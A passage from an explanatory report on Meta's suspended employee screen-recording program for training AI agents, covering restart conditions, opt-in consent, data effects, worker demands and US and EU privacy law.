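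Such systems presumably need data about what employees are doing, but Meta declined to explain how the systems work. It said only that people, not AI, decide performance ratings and promotions. Twenty-six employees have sued the company, alleging that its AI systems targeted workers on medical leave for the layoffs. Meta's statement doesn't address that allegation, and published accounts of the lawsuit don't connect it with MCI's recordings.

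Under Bosworth's April plan, agents would learn from the moments when employees step in to correct them. Meta could collect those corrections through the agents themselves, without software that records the screen. Meta also has not said whether the pause covers these corrections.

### The conditions for a restart

Meta's executives have mentioned three conditions:

| Condition | Speaker and date | How firm it is |
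|---|---|---|
| The investigation finishes | Clayton, 22 June; Bosworth, 2 July | Implied by both, with no deadline |
| Meta is confident in its data protection | Kasriel, to staff, 22 June | Explicit, but Meta alone decides when it has met the condition |
| Employees opt in | Bosworth, to staff, 2 July | Explicit, but spoken at an internal meeting |

The opt-in promise is the easiest to check, because employees would know at once if Meta began recording them without asking. Paul and Rozen reported the promise from a recording of the town hall. In September, Business Standard reported that Meta had indicated participation would be optional if MCI came back, so the company does not seem to have withdrawn the promise.

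Kasriel's condition for a restart is a weak test. He wrote that Meta would turn MCI back on only when it was "confident in the effectiveness of our data protection controls", as Ticong quotes him, but he had expressed the same confidence in his memo earlier that month. The August reporting on Project OT gives another reason for doubt. It included internal figures showing that major technical and security incidents at Meta had risen 40% from the previous year, and that the time staff spent dealing with them had risen 70%.

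A better test would try to reproduce the failure. Researchers could work with dummy recordings for a few weeks, copying them as they normally would, while a separate team tried to find the contents using an ordinary employee's account. If that team found anything, the controls would have failed. Meta could publish the result without revealing anyone's data, or hire an outside auditor to run the test. It has announced no such plan, and it has not required itself to decide what to do with the old recordings before starting new ones.

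None of the three conditions limits what the software captures, so Meta could meet all three and restart MCI with the same list of approved applications and websites.

### What opt-in would mean for consent

Opt-in would reverse Bosworth's April rule and go well beyond the June changes. In June, employees had to request a permanent exclusion, and Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request. With opt-in, MCI would not run on the computers of employees who ignored the invitation, and nobody would have to explain a medical appointment or a slow internet connection to a manager.

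Bosworth told staff that people who were comfortable could contribute and that for everyone else "it is not an issue". Employees may not believe him. Zuckerberg's promise of no further company-wide layoffs covers only 2026, and The Next Web points out that it leaves room for cuts to individual teams. If Meta restarted MCI in early 2027, it would be asking for volunteers just after the promise expired. Employees would also remember that colleagues who volunteered for an AI team in the spring had escaped the May layoffs.

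Fear of this kind can affect a choice even if no manager makes a threat. Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*, spoke to a Meta worker in London who was organizing a union and asked to remain anonymous for fear of professional reprisal. Emily Mazo, who studies collective action by tech workers at Columbia University, told Bansal that repeated layoffs have left tech workers feeling "much more precarious" than they did five or ten years ago. In Meta's staff survey, favorable sentiment fell from 74% to 55% in the first half of the year.

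Meta could reduce the pressure by hiding the list of volunteers from managers and forbidding teams to set participation targets. It could also let volunteers withdraw, although that would require a change in how it stores the data. If Meta can't identify which recordings belong to a volunteer, that person can stop future recording but can't have past recordings deleted.

There is also a problem with other people's messages. A volunteer agrees to have their own screen recorded, but the screen shows what colleagues have written to them. Suppose that a share p of employees volunteers and that someone who hasn't volunteered posts in a group chat with n other people. If volunteers are spread evenly through the company, the chance that at least one of the others is a volunteer is

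1 − (1 − p)^n

If 10% of employees volunteer and a chat has ten other members, the chance that at least one of them is a volunteer is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If 2% volunteer, it is about 18%. The chance that a single message is recorded is somewhat lower, because not every volunteer will open the chat while the software is running. But someone who posts in several such chats every day would almost certainly appear in the recordings before long.

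A full opt-in, in which Meta records only people who have agreed, would therefore require more than the consent of each laptop's owner. Meta would also have to mask messages from people who hadn't volunteered, or remove email and chat from the list of approved applications. Bosworth mentions neither in his published remarks. He compared the program to a "great human survey", but people who answer a survey usually give only their own answers, while recording a volunteer's email and chat also captures messages from colleagues.

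### What opt-in would do to the data

Zuckerberg wanted models to watch "really smart people", and volunteers may not be the people he had in mind. FutureSearch notes that engineers with AI skills have strong options outside Meta. They can refuse more safely than someone who fears for their job or depends on the company for a visa. But people who build AI models may also be more comfortable with the program and more interested in its results. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger, and Meta has published nothing about who would have volunteered if it had asked in April.

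The loss of variety is easier to predict, because it would be greatest in jobs that few people do. If each employee has a 10% chance of volunteering, a job held by 50 people will almost certainly provide at least one volunteer, but a job held by five has only a 41% chance of doing so. Meta could approach people in rare jobs directly and pay them for the recordings, but it would have to be careful, because a personal request from the company is harder to refuse than a general invitation.

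Volunteers could also provide annotated recordings, which MCI's original design did not ask for. They could record one task at a time, write down its goal, explain difficult decisions, and delete anything private before submitting the recording. OpenCUA's annotators did most of this, and given that project's results, a few thousand such recordings might be more useful than months of unlabeled screen activity. They would cost Meta more per hour because employees would have to stop their normal work to make them.

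So the program could still supply useful training data under the opt-in promise. But the promise removes much of the reason for recording ordinary work in the background, which was that Meta could collect a lot of data while asking almost nothing of its employees.

### The demand to scrap the program

An opt-in program would not satisfy the petition's organizers, who wanted no collection at all. The copy that reasonableklout posted defines computer-use data broadly, including screen content, navigation patterns and "device interaction habits", all of which a voluntary program would still collect.

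A complete ban is hard to defend on grounds of consent alone, because it would also stop employees who want to take part. The organizers have a stronger argument, which is that volunteering affects other employees. A volunteer's recordings capture colleagues' messages and could help train an agent that later does the work of someone who refused. If ten people on a team do the same job and one volunteers, the other nine can't protect their jobs by declining. Zuckerberg's argument implies that a model might learn a good deal from just one very able volunteer.

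Employees could negotiate collectively over which kinds of work Meta may record and what it may do with the resulting agents. Mazo suggested to Bansal that laws could require companies to give elected worker representatives seats on the board, or to set up other bodies through which workers share in decisions. Meta's US employees are far from having such representation. Mazo put union membership in the private tech sector at just under 6%, and the union drive at Meta is in Britain. Without a collective body, each employee would have to decide alone about something that affects the whole team.

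### Legal limits on a restart

US law seems unlikely to prevent a restart. Some states require employers to inform staff of monitoring, but an invitation to opt in would do that. The day after the pause, Stephens (2026) reported in *Meta hits pause on AI-powered employee tracking after internal data leak* that US lawmakers were pushing for new limits on employer monitoring and on the use of algorithms to manage workers. These proposals do not bind Meta now, but it could face stricter rules if it waits long enough.

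European law is a more serious obstacle. Even if Meta recorded only volunteers in the United States, their screens would still show messages from colleagues in Europe. Carolan (2026) warned in May, in *Meta’s Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor*, that the program could affect workers outside the United States. The Next Web reported in *Meta’s employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026) that the tool was collecting substantially more European data than Meta had publicly acknowledged.

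A volunteer in California can't consent for a colleague in Dublin. Engadget's *Meta's employee mouse tracking program could reportedly violate EU privacy laws* reports that Meta told employees abroad about the tool, but the GDPR requires a legal basis as well as notice. Asking the European employees for consent might not work either, because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and European regulators doubt that employees can usually give it freely when their employer asks.

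Meta might argue that "dissociated" data is no longer personal. The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous information, and California's privacy law makes a similar exception for de-identified data. Meta would have a hard time claiming the exception under either law if someone could still work out who was speaking. Removing a name from a file's label does not remove it from the text, and the June incident documentation listed private conversations, in which people often name themselves and others.

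FutureSearch expected European pressure to make Meta, at most, exclude the EU and continue the program in the United States. But Meta had already excluded laptops in the EU, so a further exception would require it to recognize what European colleagues had written on US screens and remove it from the data. The Irish Data Protection Commission does not appear to have ruled publicly on whether Meta must do this.

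### The program's status since July 2026

In early July, The Next Web reported that the keystroke logging was dormant and the investigation was still under way. Business Standard reported on 15 September that Meta had suspended MCI rather than permanently cancelled it. Its article cited Business Insider's report that the program was still off two months after the pause, so its information about the recording may date from late August. Meta does not seem to have announced the end of its investigation.

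The lack of news since then is fairly good evidence that Meta has not restarted MCI on the terms Bosworth promised. Such a restart would require inviting thousands of employees to take part, and staff have leaked nearly every earlier memo about the program to reporters. But Meta could have quietly decided never to bring the program back without the news getting out, since there might be nothing to leak.

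Before the exposure, FutureSearch gave a 5% chance that Meta would fully and permanently end MCI by the end of 2026, arguing that the company would rather modify the program than end it. That forecast will probably prove right, since a suspension does not count as a permanent end. But FutureSearch also expected the recording to continue through the year, and Meta has now kept it off for more than twice as long as it ran.
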